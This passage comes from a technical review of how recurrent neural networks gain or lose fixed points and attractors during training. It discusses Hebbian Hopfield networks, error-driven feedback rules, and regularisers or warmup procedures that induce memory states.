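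A third experiment gives better evidence that bifurcations can happen without jumps. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the same three types of network, now with 800 units, to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. Under some constant inputs, the LSTM went through bifurcations that led to periodic or chaotic behaviour. Its training curve stayed very smooth, and it predicted words better than the other two networks. During training, however, the input changed with every word, so the network never had time to settle into the behaviour the diagrams show.

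### Sudden gains and reorganised slow points

Haputhanthri and colleagues started with sudden gains in performance and looked for changes in the dynamics. They mainly trained 40-unit ReLU networks on delayed addition, with trials of 40 time steps. The numbers were between 0 and 1, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.04 of the true sum.

In one network, accuracy stayed low for 120 epochs and then rose abruptly. To see what had changed, the researchers searched for slow points, starting from 500 states the network had visited. The slow points moved into a new arrangement within a few epochs around the jump. Training from then until epoch 500 only refined this arrangement.

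Other reorganisations were easy to miss. A second network spent about 2,500 epochs on the plateau. At epoch 800, its loss spiked briefly and returned to its previous level, as it might after a bad training step, but the weights did not return to their earlier values, and the slow points had acquired a second arm. Around epoch 2,500, this structure developed into something like a plane, and performance improved.

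This network's weights changed abruptly during such events and little between them. In 19 networks that learned the task, the weight updates were also significantly larger around the final reorganisation than 400 epochs later. So a brief spike in the loss can accompany a lasting change. But the researchers illustrate the hidden kind of change with a single run, which doesn't show whether the network needed the change at epoch 800 to learn the task.

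The direction of the updates also changed. Haputhanthri and colleagues compared each update with the straight line from the current weights to the final ones, and found that the two aligned better after the reorganisation. They conclude that small gradients alone cannot explain the plateau, because the gradient also pointed in a less useful direction during it. However, the final weights are only one possible solution, so an update that points elsewhere may still be useful.

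The searches in the ReLU networks stopped at states with a small but nonzero speed. These could be slow points, or fixed points that the search had not quite reached, so the results do not establish whether a bifurcation happened.

### One fixed point from start to finish

To resolve this ambiguity, Haputhanthri and colleagues studied rank-one networks, whose fixed points they could count by finding where the speed of the single number κ changes sign. In one dimension, they could use this count to detect every basic bifurcation except the transcritical, which requires at least two fixed points.

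Of 100 such networks, each with 40 tanh units, 97 learned delayed addition. In those 97, κ was almost stationary at values from 0 to 2, a range that covers every possible sum. This region approximated a line of fixed points, so κ could stay close to whatever value it had.

The average number of fixed points jumped at the same time as accuracy. But about a fifth of the 97 networks had only one fixed point during and after the jump, so a bifurcation was common but not necessary for learning. By the end of training, at least half of the networks had only one fixed point. In a sample of just three of these networks, there would have been about an even chance that all three had more than one fixed point at some stage.

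The researchers evaluated the speed at 100 values of κ between −3 and 3, so the count could miss two fixed points less than 0.06 apart if both fell between neighbouring values. It could also miss any fixed point outside that range. Some networks may therefore have gone through a brief bifurcation that the count missed. But κ usually moves very slowly between fixed points that close together, and a 200 ms trial may be too short for them to matter.

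### What the flatness score measures

Because the number of fixed points did not track performance, Haputhanthri and colleagues measured the width of the flat region instead. Their flatness score is the total length of the intervals of κ where the speed and its rate of change with κ are both below 0.2 in absolute value. The limit on the rate of change excludes places where the speed crosses zero steeply, as it does at a strongly attracting fixed point.

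Four invented examples show how the score differs from a count of fixed points. Speeds are given per 10 ms time constant, and the last column gives the drift over half a trial, which is the shortest time the network must hold the sum.

| Speed of κ between 0 and 2 | Fixed points there | Flatness score | Largest drift in 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001(1 − κ) | 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 2 | 0.02 |
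| 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| κ(1 − κ)(κ − 2) | 3 | 0 | almost 1 |

The first two systems can hold any number between 0 and 2 to within the required 0.04, although only one of them has a fixed point. The third has the same flatness score but loses the number. Its speed is well under the 0.2 threshold, but holding a number to within 0.04 for 100 ms requires a speed of about 0.004 or less. The score is therefore a coarse measure of how well a network can store a number.

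The last system has stable fixed points at 0 and 2. It would store one bit very well but would be useless for delayed addition, and its flatness score is zero. A high score thus indicates a possible memory for continuous values, but the score does not measure how well a network stores discrete ones.

In the trained networks, flatness rose sharply at the end of the plateau and then kept growing with accuracy. The average rank correlation between flatness and accuracy was 0.87, whereas the number of fixed points showed no clear relationship with accuracy. However, flatness also had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the number of epochs relative to the jump. Any two quantities that rise during training will have a high rank correlation, so 0.87 is weak evidence that flatness caused the improvement. The networks that learned with a single fixed point are stronger evidence, because they show that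 the task does not require a bifurcation.

### Why the results differ

Delayed addition requires a network to store a continuous value, which favours a flat region over isolated attractors. New fixed points are more likely to appear during learning when the network must store one of a few discrete items. They did so for the discrete patterns in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* and for the fixed-point part of Hazelden and Shea-Brown's joint task.

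DelMastro and colleagues found a similar coincidence in a second task, where the network had to remember which of two states it was in. Most inputs were a null symbol, which left the state unchanged. The symbol *b* always set it to state 2, while *a* set it to state 1 or 2 depending on how long ago the last non-null symbol appeared. At first, the network had one stable fixed point under the null symbol, and every hidden state decayed to it. A second stable fixed point appeared after 89 ± 18 training iterations in 15 runs, at about the time that accuracy on *a* began to leave its plateau. The network then had one stable fixed point for each of the task's two states.

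Accuracy kept improving gradually until training ended after about 450 iterations, because the network still had to learn to measure the time. The same researchers' time-of-day task also shows that a bifurcation may not be enough. When they lengthened the training sequences from 60 to 180 steps, accuracy on *a* passed 75% only after the fixed point had become more unstable, because longer sequences require a more precise oscillation.

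A discrete task does not guarantee a bifurcation, though. The orthogonal network classified sequences without one, so the architecture matters too.

Studies also differ in whether they examine sudden improvements or sudden drops in performance. When Eisenmann and colleagues trained a network on voltage recordings, the loss rose because a bifurcation removed behaviour that the network had already learned. Losing an attractor that the network is using harms performance immediately, but a new attractor helps only if the hidden state can reach it.

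For the tanh unit with b = 0.1, the effect of the bifurcation on the loss depends on whether w rises or falls through 1.30. As w rises past 1.30, a second stable state appears near −0.48. A unit at the original state, 0.82, stays there, so its output and loss barely change. If training later reduces w below 1.30 while the unit is storing something at the negative state, that state vanishes and the unit moves to the positive one, which can cause a large jump in the loss. Hazelden and Shea-Brown similarly expect a bifurcation to matter less when it happens far from the states that the network visits.

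Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers identify fixed points. A diagram of long-run behavior can mistake slow points for fixed points, and it can also miss slow points that hold memories. In their classification task, Ribeiro and colleagues discarded the first 400 time steps. A slow point that takes 10,000 steps to leave would look like a fixed point in their diagram. One that takes 300 steps to leave could be missing from the diagram even if it held a memory throughout a 100-step trial.

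In the 2024 workshop version, *Why Do Recurrent Neural Networks Suddenly Learn?*, Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues described "high-dimensional bifurcations" as the link between the plateau and the sudden gain in delayed addition. In the 2025 article, they wrote of "geometric restructuring" instead, because slow points can appear or change without a bifurcation. The model in *A ghost mechanism* shows how such changes can still improve performance abruptly.

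Even in a discrete task, the number of fixed points may be a poor indicator of performance. *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) describes four types of solution to a single working-memory task, which differ in the number of stable fixed points and how the networks use them. Some networks held the memory at a fixed point, while activity in others kept moving along a slow path.

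In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) changed the fixed points of trained networks while keeping performance almost constant. They started with 64-unit tanh networks that solved the three-channel flip-flop task with eight stable fixed points. They repeatedly moved the weights in directions that hardly affected the output, then used gradient descent to correct any difference from the original output.

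Along one such path, all eight fixed points disappeared, but accuracy stayed above 99.9%. Between input pulses, the hidden state kept moving within one of eight separate regions, mostly in directions that did not affect the output. The memory was still discrete, but it could no longer have been detected by counting fixed points.

This procedure shows that fixed points can vanish from a network with a discrete memory without a jump in performance. It doesn't show how often such changes happen in ordinary training, because it deliberately selects changes that preserve the output. The resulting networks still differed in some respects. One that Huang and colleagues had steered towards different dynamics gradually lost its memories when they prolonged the period without input, and another recovered less well when they disturbed its hidden state.

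## Networks trained by Hebbian and feedback rules

*Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* gives the most complete record of bifurcations in a learning network. Essex, Janson and colleagues followed the fixed points of an 81-unit network while it learned six random patterns by a Hebbian rule, which uses no gradients and strengthens the connection between two units when they are active together.

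### The network and its learning rule

A Hopfield network is an associative memory. If it starts from a distorted version of a stored pattern, it should settle at the attractor that represents that pattern. This one runs in continuous time:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + g Σⱼ F(ωᵢⱼ) F(xⱼ) + A Iᵢ(t)
dωᵢⱼ/dt = (−ωᵢⱼ + F(xᵢ) F(xⱼ)) / B

Here xᵢ is the state of unit i, ωᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and Iᵢ is the input. F is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has slope 1.4 at zero. The constants are g = 0.3, A = 30 and B = 300. The weights are symmetric (ωᵢⱼ = ωⱼᵢ) and no unit connects to itself, so there are 3,240 distinct weights, all close to zero at the start.

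Each pattern consists of 81 values of +1 or −1. The network receives each of the six patterns for 12 time units, and the cycle repeats until time 6,000. The input determines the sign of every unit's state because it contributes 30, while the other units together contribute at most about 17.5. While a pattern is on, each weight moves towards a target of roughly +1 if the two units have the same sign in that pattern, and −1 if they have opposite signs. It covers about 4% of the distance to that target in 12 time units. Over many cycles, each weight settles into a small oscillation around the average of its six targets.

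### Freezing the weights

Strictly speaking, the learning network has no bifurcations, because its states and weights evolve together while its parameters g, A and B stay the same. To give "a bifurcation during training" a precise meaning, Essex and colleagues take the weights at one moment t of learning, hold them constant, switch off the input and run the network on a separate clock, t′:

dxᵢ/dt′ = −xᵢ + g Σⱼ F(ωᵢⱼ(t)) F(xⱼ)

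This frozen network has ordinary fixed points. All 3,240 weights depend on the single number t, so t can serve as the bifurcation parameter.

Two properties of the network simplify the analysis. Symmetric weights make all the eigenvalues real and rule out oscillations, so every attractor is a fixed point. Because F(−x) = −F(x), every nonzero fixed point x has a counterpart at −x.

### From one attractor to eight

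| Learning time | Change | Attractors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the state at zero is stable | 1 |
| 6.5 | Pitchfork at zero, during the first pattern | 2 |
| 22.9 | Two simultaneous saddle-nodes, near the end of the second pattern | 4 |
| 35.9 | Four saddle-nodes at almost the same time, at the end of the third pattern | 8 |
| 200 | | 2 |
| 500 | | 6 |
| 509.0 | Two saddle-nodes remove a mirror pair | two fewer |
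| 522.4 | Two saddle-nodes add a mirror pair | two more |
| 6,000 | End of training | 8 |

During the first pattern, all the weights grow in size at about the same rate. The pitchfork occurs when the state at zero becomes unstable, which happens when g × 1.4² × 80 × (size of the weights) reaches 1. This requires weights of size about 0.021, which they reach after about 6.6 time units.

At that moment the weights reflect only the first pattern, so the two new attractors lie close to that pattern and its mirror image. By the end of training, however, the same two attractors store patterns 3 and 4, which shows that an attractor does not always end up storing the pattern that was present when it formed.

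The number of attractors does not rise steadily, and by time 200 it had fallen from eight to two. The diagram of early bifurcations ends at time 38, so it does not show how this happened. The researchers found the two attractors by running the frozen network from the six patterns, from states near them and from 1,000 random states. This method can miss an attractor with a very small basin.

### Saddles as basin boundaries

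Most of the frozen network's fixed points are unstable. The states that converge to a saddle with exactly one unstable direction form an 80-dimensional surface, which can separate two basins in the 81-dimensional space, just as a wall can divide a room. A saddle with two unstable directions attracts only a 79-dimensional set, which has too few dimensions to divide the space.

Essex and colleagues checked this by taking flat slices through four of these saddles and recording where the network settled from a grid of starting states. In every slice, the saddle lay on a boundary between basins, to within numerical error. These are also the saddles that appear and disappear with attractors in saddle-node bifurcations. When learning brings an attractor close to one of them, the basin boundary is also close, so a small disturbance can erase the memory before the bifurcation does.

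The two oldest attractors had the largest basins in slices near the origin. They also formed near the origin, so these slices are biased toward them, and the result does not show that older memories are more robust in general.

### Which attractors hold a pattern

An attractor counted as a true memory if the network reached it from a training pattern and from states close to that pattern. An attractor reached from several training patterns was a blend, and one reached from none was spurious.

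Of the eight final attractors, five were true memories and three were spurious. Patterns 2, 3, 4 and 6 each had their own attractor, while patterns 1 and 5 shared one. (The article's text lists pattern 1 instead of pattern 4 among the separate memories, but the colours in its figures indicate pattern 4.) With another set of six random patterns, the same network formed a separate memory for every pattern. Whether the network stored every pattern separately therefore depended on the patterns as well as the rule.

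The mirror symmetry could explain the spurious memories. A saddle-node bifurcation that creates an attractor for one pattern also creates the attractor's mirror image, which represents no pattern unless another one lies in its basin. Patterns 3 and 4 occupy a mirror pair of attractors. The three spurious attractors are probably the mirror images of the other three true memories.

### How learning erases memories

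The same kind of bifurcation can destroy an attractor. At time 508.9, two attractors had each moved very close to a saddle, and by 509.0 both pairs were gone. The eigenvalue closest to zero approached zero from below at each attractor and from above at each saddle, as happens in a saddle-node bifurcation. Pattern 5 had its own attractor at time 500 but not at 2,000. Essex and colleagues do not say whether that attractor was one of the two that vanished.

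Memories can disappear during a single task because each pattern pulls the weights in a different direction. The full process can be seen in a three-unit network, which has only three weights, so its bifurcation border is a surface in three-dimensional space. The weights crossed this border at about time 48, creating two attractors. They crossed back at about 52, leaving only the state at zero, and crossed in the original direction again at about 79. For the 81-unit network, the researchers computed only one slice of one border, at the moment when two attractors formed, so the claim that its weights cross the same borders in both directions is an inference.

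The evidence is more direct for a switch between tasks. At time 6,000, the researchers replaced the six patterns with six new ones. At about 6,065, before the new patterns had completed one cycle, one old memory and its spurious mirror image collided with saddle points and vanished. Given the rule's time constant, about 80% of the old task's contribution to each weight remained. The memory disappeared abruptly although the weights had changed gradually, so the amount of old training left in the weights is a poor guide to what the network can still recall.

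### How much of this was new

Essex and colleagues argue that earlier studies had not rigorously shown bifurcations during training. They say that Ribeiro and colleagues, and Haputhanthri and colleagues in a 2024 workshop paper, did not clearly identify the types of attractor or bifurcation involved. They also criticise the workshop paper for redefining a bifurcation as a qualitative change in the arrangement of slow points, detecting it through a sudden change in the loss, and using the number of epochs as the parameter even though it is not continuous.

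The objections to the definition and the detection method are sound, because slow points can rearrange and performance can jump without a bifurcation.

The objection that epochs are discrete is weaker. One can draw a straight line between the weights before and after an update and use the position along it as a continuous parameter. If a tanh network has different numbers of fixed points at the two ends, at least one bifurcation must occur along the line, although its type may depend on the path chosen. Essex and colleagues also calculated the fixed points at selected times and drew smooth curves between them.

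Their claim that rigorous analysis was lacking is too broad. The studies by Tino, DelMastro, Eisenmann and their colleagues had already tracked fixed points through training and identified bifurcations. Freezing the weights was not new either, since Siri, Berry and colleagues (2007) had held them constant within each learning epoch in *A mathematical analysis of the effects of Hebbian learning rules*. The advance is the detail of the record, which includes both stable and unstable fixed points of a smooth network with 81 units, followed at closely spaced times and classified by their eigenvalues.

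### Hebbian learning without symmetric weights

A Hebbian network with asymmetric weights can oscillate or behave chaotically. Siri and colleagues began with chaotic networks of 100 units and applied a Hebbian rule that also made old weights decay. In their example, activity was chaotic at epoch 1, periodic at epoch 5 and at a fixed point by epoch 100. *Effects of Hebbian learning on the dynamics and structure of random networks* (2007) describes a network with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, in which the same sequence took about 290 epochs.

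Siri and colleagues explain the loss of chaos with an upper limit on the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is positive in a chaotic network. The limit falls as the weights shrink and as the units saturate, because a saturated unit barely responds to small changes in its input. Learning simplified the network's one attractor rather than adding others.

Hebbian learning can also produce oscillations instead of fixed points. In *Learning limit cycles via Hebbian synaptic plasticity*, Fournier, Spallanzani and Urbani (2026) combined Hebbian weights with fixed random interactions and drove the system with a periodic input. After they froze the weights and removed the input, the system remained chaotic, settled at a fixed point or kept oscillating, depending on the strength of the input and of the learning. The oscillations had a slightly different period from the input.

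Asymmetry also changes how memories are lost. Pereira-Obilinovic, Aljadeff and Brunel (2021), in *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks*, studied sparse networks that store a continuing stream of patterns while older contributions to the weights decay. Recent patterns are stable fixed points. Beyond a critical age, a chaotic attractor replaces a pattern's fixed point, and activity fluctuates but still resembles the pattern. Still older patterns become unstable, and the network moves to a more recent memory. A pattern can therefore remain in memory after its stable fixed point is gone, so counting stable fixed points would underestimate how long memories last.

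Without this decay, a classical network that receives too many patterns loses all of them at once. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues attribute this to the patterns being statistically alike, so whatever makes one irretrievable makes the rest irretrievable too. Decay makes the patterns differ by age, which lets the network lose them one by one.

### From chaos to stability through learned feedback

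A rule driven by errors can also end chaos. Vaidya (2026), in *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed a network whose random recurrent weights Jᵢⱼ never change. Its output y returns to the units through fixed random weights Wᵢ, and only the output weights wᵢ learn:

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + g Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ) + Wᵢ y,  y = Σᵢ wᵢ tanh(xᵢ)
dwᵢ/dt = (α/N)(y\* − y) tanh(xᵢ)

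Here y\* is the target, N is the number of units and α is a small learning rate. (The article prints g² in the network equation, but its later formulas correspond to g.) As the output grows, the feedback adds a steady component to each unit's input. This pushes the units towards the flat parts of the tanh curve, where they amplify small differences less.

The theory replaces the many units with equations for their average statistics, which become exact as N grows. Because learning is slow, the fluctuations are nearly in equilibrium with the current output at every moment. If u is the variance of a unit's state and ŷ = y/√N is the normalised output, chaos ends when

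1 = g² E[(1 − tanh²(√u z))²] and u = g² E[tanh²(√u z)] + ŷ²

where E is the average over a normally distributed z. The first condition says that small differences between two copies of the network stop growing. For g = 1.3, the solution is u ≈ 0.5 and ŷ ≈ 0.2. With a target of ŷ = 1, the network thus becomes stable when its output is only a fifth of what it should be. The learning rate affects when this happens but not the output at which it happens.

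To test the theory, Vaidya simulated 33 networks of 5,000 units with g = 1.3, α = 0.007 and a constant target. Learning accelerated at different times in different runs, which the theory does not predict, so Vaidya aligned the runs at the point where each reached an output of 0.8. The average output and the correlations between activity at different times then agreed closely with the theory.

The shift guarantees agreement at one point of the curve, so the comparison tests the curve's shape rather than its timing. The shift does not affect the prediction about ŷ, because moving a run in time does not change its outputs. The fluctuations did disappear at about 0.2, though the test covers only one value of g.

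A network can produce a constant target without selecting between memories, and Vaidya did not freeze the weights to look for other attractors. With the weights frozen, the equations have the same mirror symmetry as the Hopfield network's, so if the learned state is stable, there must be another stable state with the opposite output.

### What carries over to gradient descent

Vaidya's rule is a simple form of gradient descent on the squared output error, except that it ignores how the output weights affect the hidden states through the feedback. Beer and Barak (2018), in *One step back, two steps forward*, had used essentially the same rule in 500-unit networks that had to hold one of a range of values. Each trial created a fixed point at the value just trained, and the next trial destroyed it. After 300 trials the network had one attractor, and another 10,000 trials did not help.

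FORCE, which trains the same output weights, preserved the earlier fixed points. It records which directions the network's activity has already occupied and makes smaller changes along them. When Beer and Barak erased this record after every trial, the network lost its earlier fixed points, as it had under the simpler rule. This is good causal evidence that protecting those directions preserves the attractors. An error-driven rule, like Hebbian learning, can therefore cause forgetting by destroying attractors, and this can happen within a single task.

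The interference was worst when the states for different values were highly correlated. With only two values, the simpler rule eventually learned both, and learned faster when they were further apart. These networks trained on one trial at a time. Averaging the gradient over many trials should reduce such reversals, but does not remove the competition between tasks that Hazelden and Shea-Brown describe near a bifurcation.

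The method of freezing the weights works for any learning rule, and saddle-node bifurcations can occur without symmetric weights or a Hebbian rule. However, the mirror pairs in the 81-unit network depend on the absence of biases, and a network with asymmetric weights can also gain or lose attractors through oscillations and chaos.

The rules differ most in how they respond to a bifurcation. Essex and colleagues say their results resolve a paradox in earlier work, which treated bifurcations as both necessary for memory and harmful to learning. But their Hebbian rule uses no error signal, and no weight can change by more than about 0.007 per time unit, however sensitive the states become. Their network can therefore cross a bifurcation without the oversized updates that gradient descent may make there. Without an error signal, the rule also cannot detect that two patterns share an attractor,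 whereas gradient descent can use the resulting error to separate them.

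## Experiments that force attractors to form or prevent bifurcations

Checkpoint studies mostly show that an attractor appears at about the same training step as performance improves. Intervening in training is a stronger test of cause. If a network learns slowly because it lacks attractors, supplying attractors or slow states early should speed up learning. If bifurcations disrupt learning, preventing them should help. Researchers have reported success with both approaches.

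### Penalising speed after the task is learned

Haviv and colleagues intervened late. After 140,000 training steps on delayed classification, they continued for another 5,000 with a new loss:

L′ = L + λ Σᵢ S(ξᵢ)

Here L is the original loss, S(ξᵢ) is the speed of the hidden state at a point ξᵢ that represents class i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The point ξᵢ was either the class's slow point or the average of its hidden states. The average worked about as well and required no search.

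For comparison, other networks trained for the same 5,000 extra steps without the penalty. The penalised networks were far more accurate at very long delays, and their accuracy at ordinary delays hardly changed. This held for GRUs and LSTMs, both sets of images and both curricula. Because both groups had the same amount of extra training, this is good evidence that the penalty prolonged the memories. It is weaker evidence about how networks first acquire a memory, because these networks could already do the task.

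In a single tanh unit, such a penalty can create attractors. Suppose the recurrent weight w is 0.9 and the bias b is 0, so that zero is the only fixed point, and the average states for two classes are 0.5 and −0.5. The speed at both points is 0.078. It can reach zero at both only if b = 0 and w = 1.10, so the penalty drives w through the pitchfork bifurcation at w = 1 and gives each class its own stable state. A penalty at 0.5 alone need not cause a bifurcation, because raising b to 0.10 would move the unit's only fixed point to 0.5.

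The penalty also avoids the vanishing gradient, because it compares states only one time step apart. At w = 0.9, the speed at 0.5 changes at a rate of 0.41 per unit change in w, while the state 100 steps after starting at 0.5 changes at a rate of only about 0.0011.

A gated unit can satisfy the penalty on speed without gaining an attractor. If a gate with value z blends the old state with the new one, the speed is (1 − z) times that of the plain unit. With a recurrent weight w = 0.9 and z = 0.999, zero is the only fixed point, but its multiplier is 0.9999, so activity takes about 6,900 time steps to halve. The unit would seem to have a lasting memory in any test of 1,000 steps. Haviv and colleagues used gated networks and measured speeds rather than multipliers, so their experiment doesn't show whether the penalty created attractors or only lengthened time constants.

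### Units that hold their values

Schmidt, Koppe and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems with multiple time scales and long-range dependencies*, applied a penalty from the start of training. They worked with the same kind of piecewise-linear network as Eisenmann and colleagues, with parameters A, W and h, and chose some of its units to serve as memory. The penalty, called manifold attractor regularization, is

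τ [ Σᵢ (Aᵢᵢ − 1)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼ² + Σᵢ hᵢ² ]

where i runs over the memory units, j over all units, and τ sets the strength. If the penalty reaches zero, each memory unit keeps its previous value and adds any new input to it. Every value is then a fixed point with a multiplier of 1. The other units remain free to compute.

Schmidt and colleagues penalised only some units so that the network would keep a wide range of behaviour. They point out that forcing the whole recurrent matrix to be orthogonal prevents the network from being chaotic or having several separate attractors.

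Haputhanthri and colleagues used this method to test what causes the plateau in delayed addition. When they set half of a network's 40 units to the memory configuration before training, the plateau disappeared. When they started from ordinary weights and applied a weak penalty, the plateau was shorter, and the slow points reorganised at weights closer to the initial ones.

In networks with both the special initial weights and the penalty, a linear decoder could recover the two numbers from the memory units throughout the trial, but less well from the other units. Ordinary networks trained on the same 60-step trials failed to retain either number.

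These results are strong evidence that the lack of a suitable memory limited learning on this task. However, the intervention supplies most of the solution, because a memory unit already adds up its inputs and holds the total. Schmidt and colleagues solved the task by hand using two units, one of which was a perfect integrator. The penalty supplies an extremely long time constant rather than separate attractors, so its success is little evidence about discrete memory.

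### Penalising change throughout a trial

Haputhanthri and colleagues then designed a penalty that doesn't prescribe any particular weights. Temporal consistency regularization adds the following term to the loss, multiplied by a strength λ:

(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ (xᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t−1))²

Here T is the length of the trial and i indexes a chosen subset of units. The term doesn't require a list of classes and applies to any recurrent architecture. In delayed addition, stronger penalties shortened the plateau, but generally less than manifold attractor regularization did.

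The penalty had its largest effect on a task in which the network had to report which of two input channels had carried more pulses. The networks had 50 tanh units, and their initial recurrent weights had a standard deviation of 4/√50 (about 0.57), which is large enough to make an infinitely large network chaotic. After 30,000 epochs, 14 of 20 networks with the penalty on half of their units had learned the task, compared with none of the 20 ordinary networks.

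That difference is much too large to be chance, but new attractors may not fully explain it. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, also helped more networks to learn. It greatly reduced the singular values of the recurrent matrix, which probably took the networks out of the strongly connected regime. The temporal penalty reduced these values less, but it may still have helped partly by making activity less chaotic. Haputhanthri and colleagues leave open whether the trained networks were still chaotic.

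The benefit also depended on poor initial weights. With ordinary initial weights, networks learned the pulse task without the penalty, and adding it improved the result only slightly. In delayed addition, a strong penalty often slowed learning after the plateau. This fits the idea that the penalty helps a network find a suitable memory but makes that memory harder to refine.

The three-channel flip-flop is a more relevant test of discrete memory. Strongly connected networks learned it faster with the penalty than without it. The researchers report how fast and how well these networks learned, but not how many fixed points they had, so the result doesn't show that attractors formed earlier.

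### Twenty-five attractors without a task

An online version of the penalty provides more direct evidence that slowing activity can create discrete attractors. After each update of the network's state, it changes the weight from unit j to unit i by

ΔWᵢⱼ = −λ (rᵢ(t) − rᵢ(t−Δt)) rⱼ(t−Δt)

where r is a unit's activity and Δt is one time step. If unit i has just become more active, the rule weakens its connections from units with positive activity and strengthens those from units with negative activity. Both changes oppose the rise. The rule uses neither a target output nor backpropagation through time.

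Haputhanthri and colleagues applied the rule to a network of 400 tanh units. They presented 25 brief cues, each through its own input channel, and let the rule act for a short period after each cue ended, which trained the network to hold whatever state the cue had produced. After only 12 passes through the cues, the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian at the stored states was no longer positive, which indicates that nearby states no longer moved away. Each cue then led the network to a different fixed point, where it stayed after the cue ended.

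The time constant of every unit was fixed in this experiment, so the rule could not slow the network by closing a gate. The eigenvalues also test stability, which a measurement of speed doesn't. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a local rule can produce separate attractors, but it doesn't show whether they would speed up learning on a task. Haputhanthri and colleagues also don't know what prevents the rule from eventually driving all weights to zero, which would leave the network with a single resting state.

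### Warming up a network before training

Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021), in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, gave networks many stable states before training them on the task. They first defined a measure of how many attractors a network's inputs can reach. To compute it, they took a set of hidden states produced by different input sequences, ran the network from each under the same constant input, and divided the number of distinct final states by the number of starting states. If three of four starting states end at one attractor and the fourth at another, the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

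In ordinary GRUs, the loss on a memory task began to fall when this score began to rise. To test whether the relationship was causal, Lambrechts and colleagues raised the score directly, in a procedure they call warmup:

1. Sample input sequences from the training data and take a hidden state from each.
2. Run the network from these states under a constant random input, for up to 200 time steps.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent so that the final states differ from one another.
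4. Repeat for about 100 gradient steps, gradually lengthening the run in step 2. Then start ordinary training.

The score is based on counts, so it has no useful gradient. Step 3 therefore replaces the yes-or-no test of whether two final states coincide by a smooth measure. If the distance d between the states (after a tanh) exceeds the tolerance ε, the pair counts as coinciding to the degree ε/d.

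In the copy task, a network receives a stream of random numbers and must report the first one at the end. With streams of 50, 300 and 600 numbers, the conventionally initialised networks had an average squared error above 0.5 after 50 epochs, compared with below 0.001 for the warmed-up networks.

A second task required remembering only one bit: an agent saw a sign at the start of a corridor and had to turn in the matching direction at the far end. For a corridor of length 200, all the warmed-up networks learned the best policy before any conventional network did, except for one kind of LSTM discussed below.

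Warmup probably succeeds, even though Bengio and colleagues argued that gradients vanish inside robust attractors, because it leaves the network with less to learn. Different early inputs already lead to different final states, so training can adjust the output weights to tell those states apart, and the gradient for the output weights doesn't have to travel back through the delay.

Warmup reduced precision. Warmed-up LSTMs and GRUs were less accurate than ordinary ones at classifying MNIST digits from shuffled pixels. To store a number between −3 and 3 in separate attractors with a squared error of 0.001, a network would need about 55 levels spaced about 0.11 apart. Six two-state units can provide 64 levels, so the good results on the copy task are compatible with discrete storage, but a task that depends on fine differences also needs transients.

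Lambrechts and colleagues split each layer in two and warmed up only one half. These networks were among the best on all four supervised tasks. Their advantage was clearest on a task that required both careful processing and a long memory, in which they received an image line by line, followed by 472 blank lines.

### Attractors or long time constants?

Warmup, too, might work by lengthening time constants. The researchers usually measured the score after 2,000 time steps and treated two final states as the same only if they were within 0.0001 of each other. A difference of 1 that decays with a time constant of 600 steps is still 0.036 after 2,000 steps, so they would have counted two attractors where there was only one. The difference would take about 5,500 steps to fall below 0.0001.

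The exceptional LSTM started with gate biases that gave its memory cells long time constants, up to a chosen maximum. With a maximum of 600 steps, it did about as well on the 600-step copy task as networks built from two-state units, and warming it up didn't significantly improve its performance. Lambrechts and colleagues attribute its success to multiple stable states because its score rose during training. But the score can't distinguish such states from slow decay on this time scale, so the long time constants alone may have been enough.

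The corridor task supports the opposite conclusion, because the LSTMs with long time constants were always among the worst performers on it. The researchers also measured the score of ordinary GRUs on this task after 10,000 steps, which excludes most states that decay over a few hundred steps, and it rose as the agents improved. These results are better evidence that discrete attractors matter when the network has to store a discrete fact. But warmup changes many properties of the weights at once, and no control network received 100 gradient steps towards a different goal.

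### A unit with two stable states built in

Another way to supply attractors is to design them into the units. In *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020) changed the GRU so that each unit excites itself:

h(t) = c h(t−1) + (1 − c) tanh(input + a h(t−1))

The gate c lies between 0 and 1 and sets how slowly the state changes. The feedback strength a lies between 0 and 2 and can change at every time step, depending on the unit's input and state. When a and c are constant and there is no input, the unit is the gated tanh unit from earlier sections, with a in place of the recurrent weight. Vecoven and colleagues prove that it undergoes a pitchfork bifurcation at a = 1. The network can therefore switch a unit between one stable state and two during a trial without changing any weights.

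They tested two versions on the copy task. In the basic version, a unit's past state affects only that unit within its layer. In the other, units in the same layer also influence one another's values of a and c. The table gives the mean squared error over three runs, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.

| Delay in time steps | Basic version | Version with shared control | GRU | LSTM |
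|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.0013 | 0.0007 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 600 | 0.16 | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The pattern was similar for MNIST digits presented one pixel at a time. Without a delay, the GRU was the most accurate, at 98.8%, compared with 97.0% for the basic bistable network. When 300 black pixels followed the image, the GRU's accuracy fell to 10.8%, close to chance, while the bistable network's was 97.6%.

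The GRU failed because of how it was trained, not because it lacked capacity. In another task, the network had to recall five marked numbers from a noisy stream of 400. When all five came at least 200 steps before the end, the GRU did no better than guessing. When they could come anywhere, its error was 0.0001, which it could not have reached if it had forgotten the early ones. Examples with short delays had apparently taught it to handle long delays, much as a curriculum does. The bistable networks learned the task without such examples.

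When a relevant number arrived in this task, the proportion of units whose value of a was above 1 tended to rise in two of the network's four layers. This suggests that the network used its extra stable states to store the numbers.

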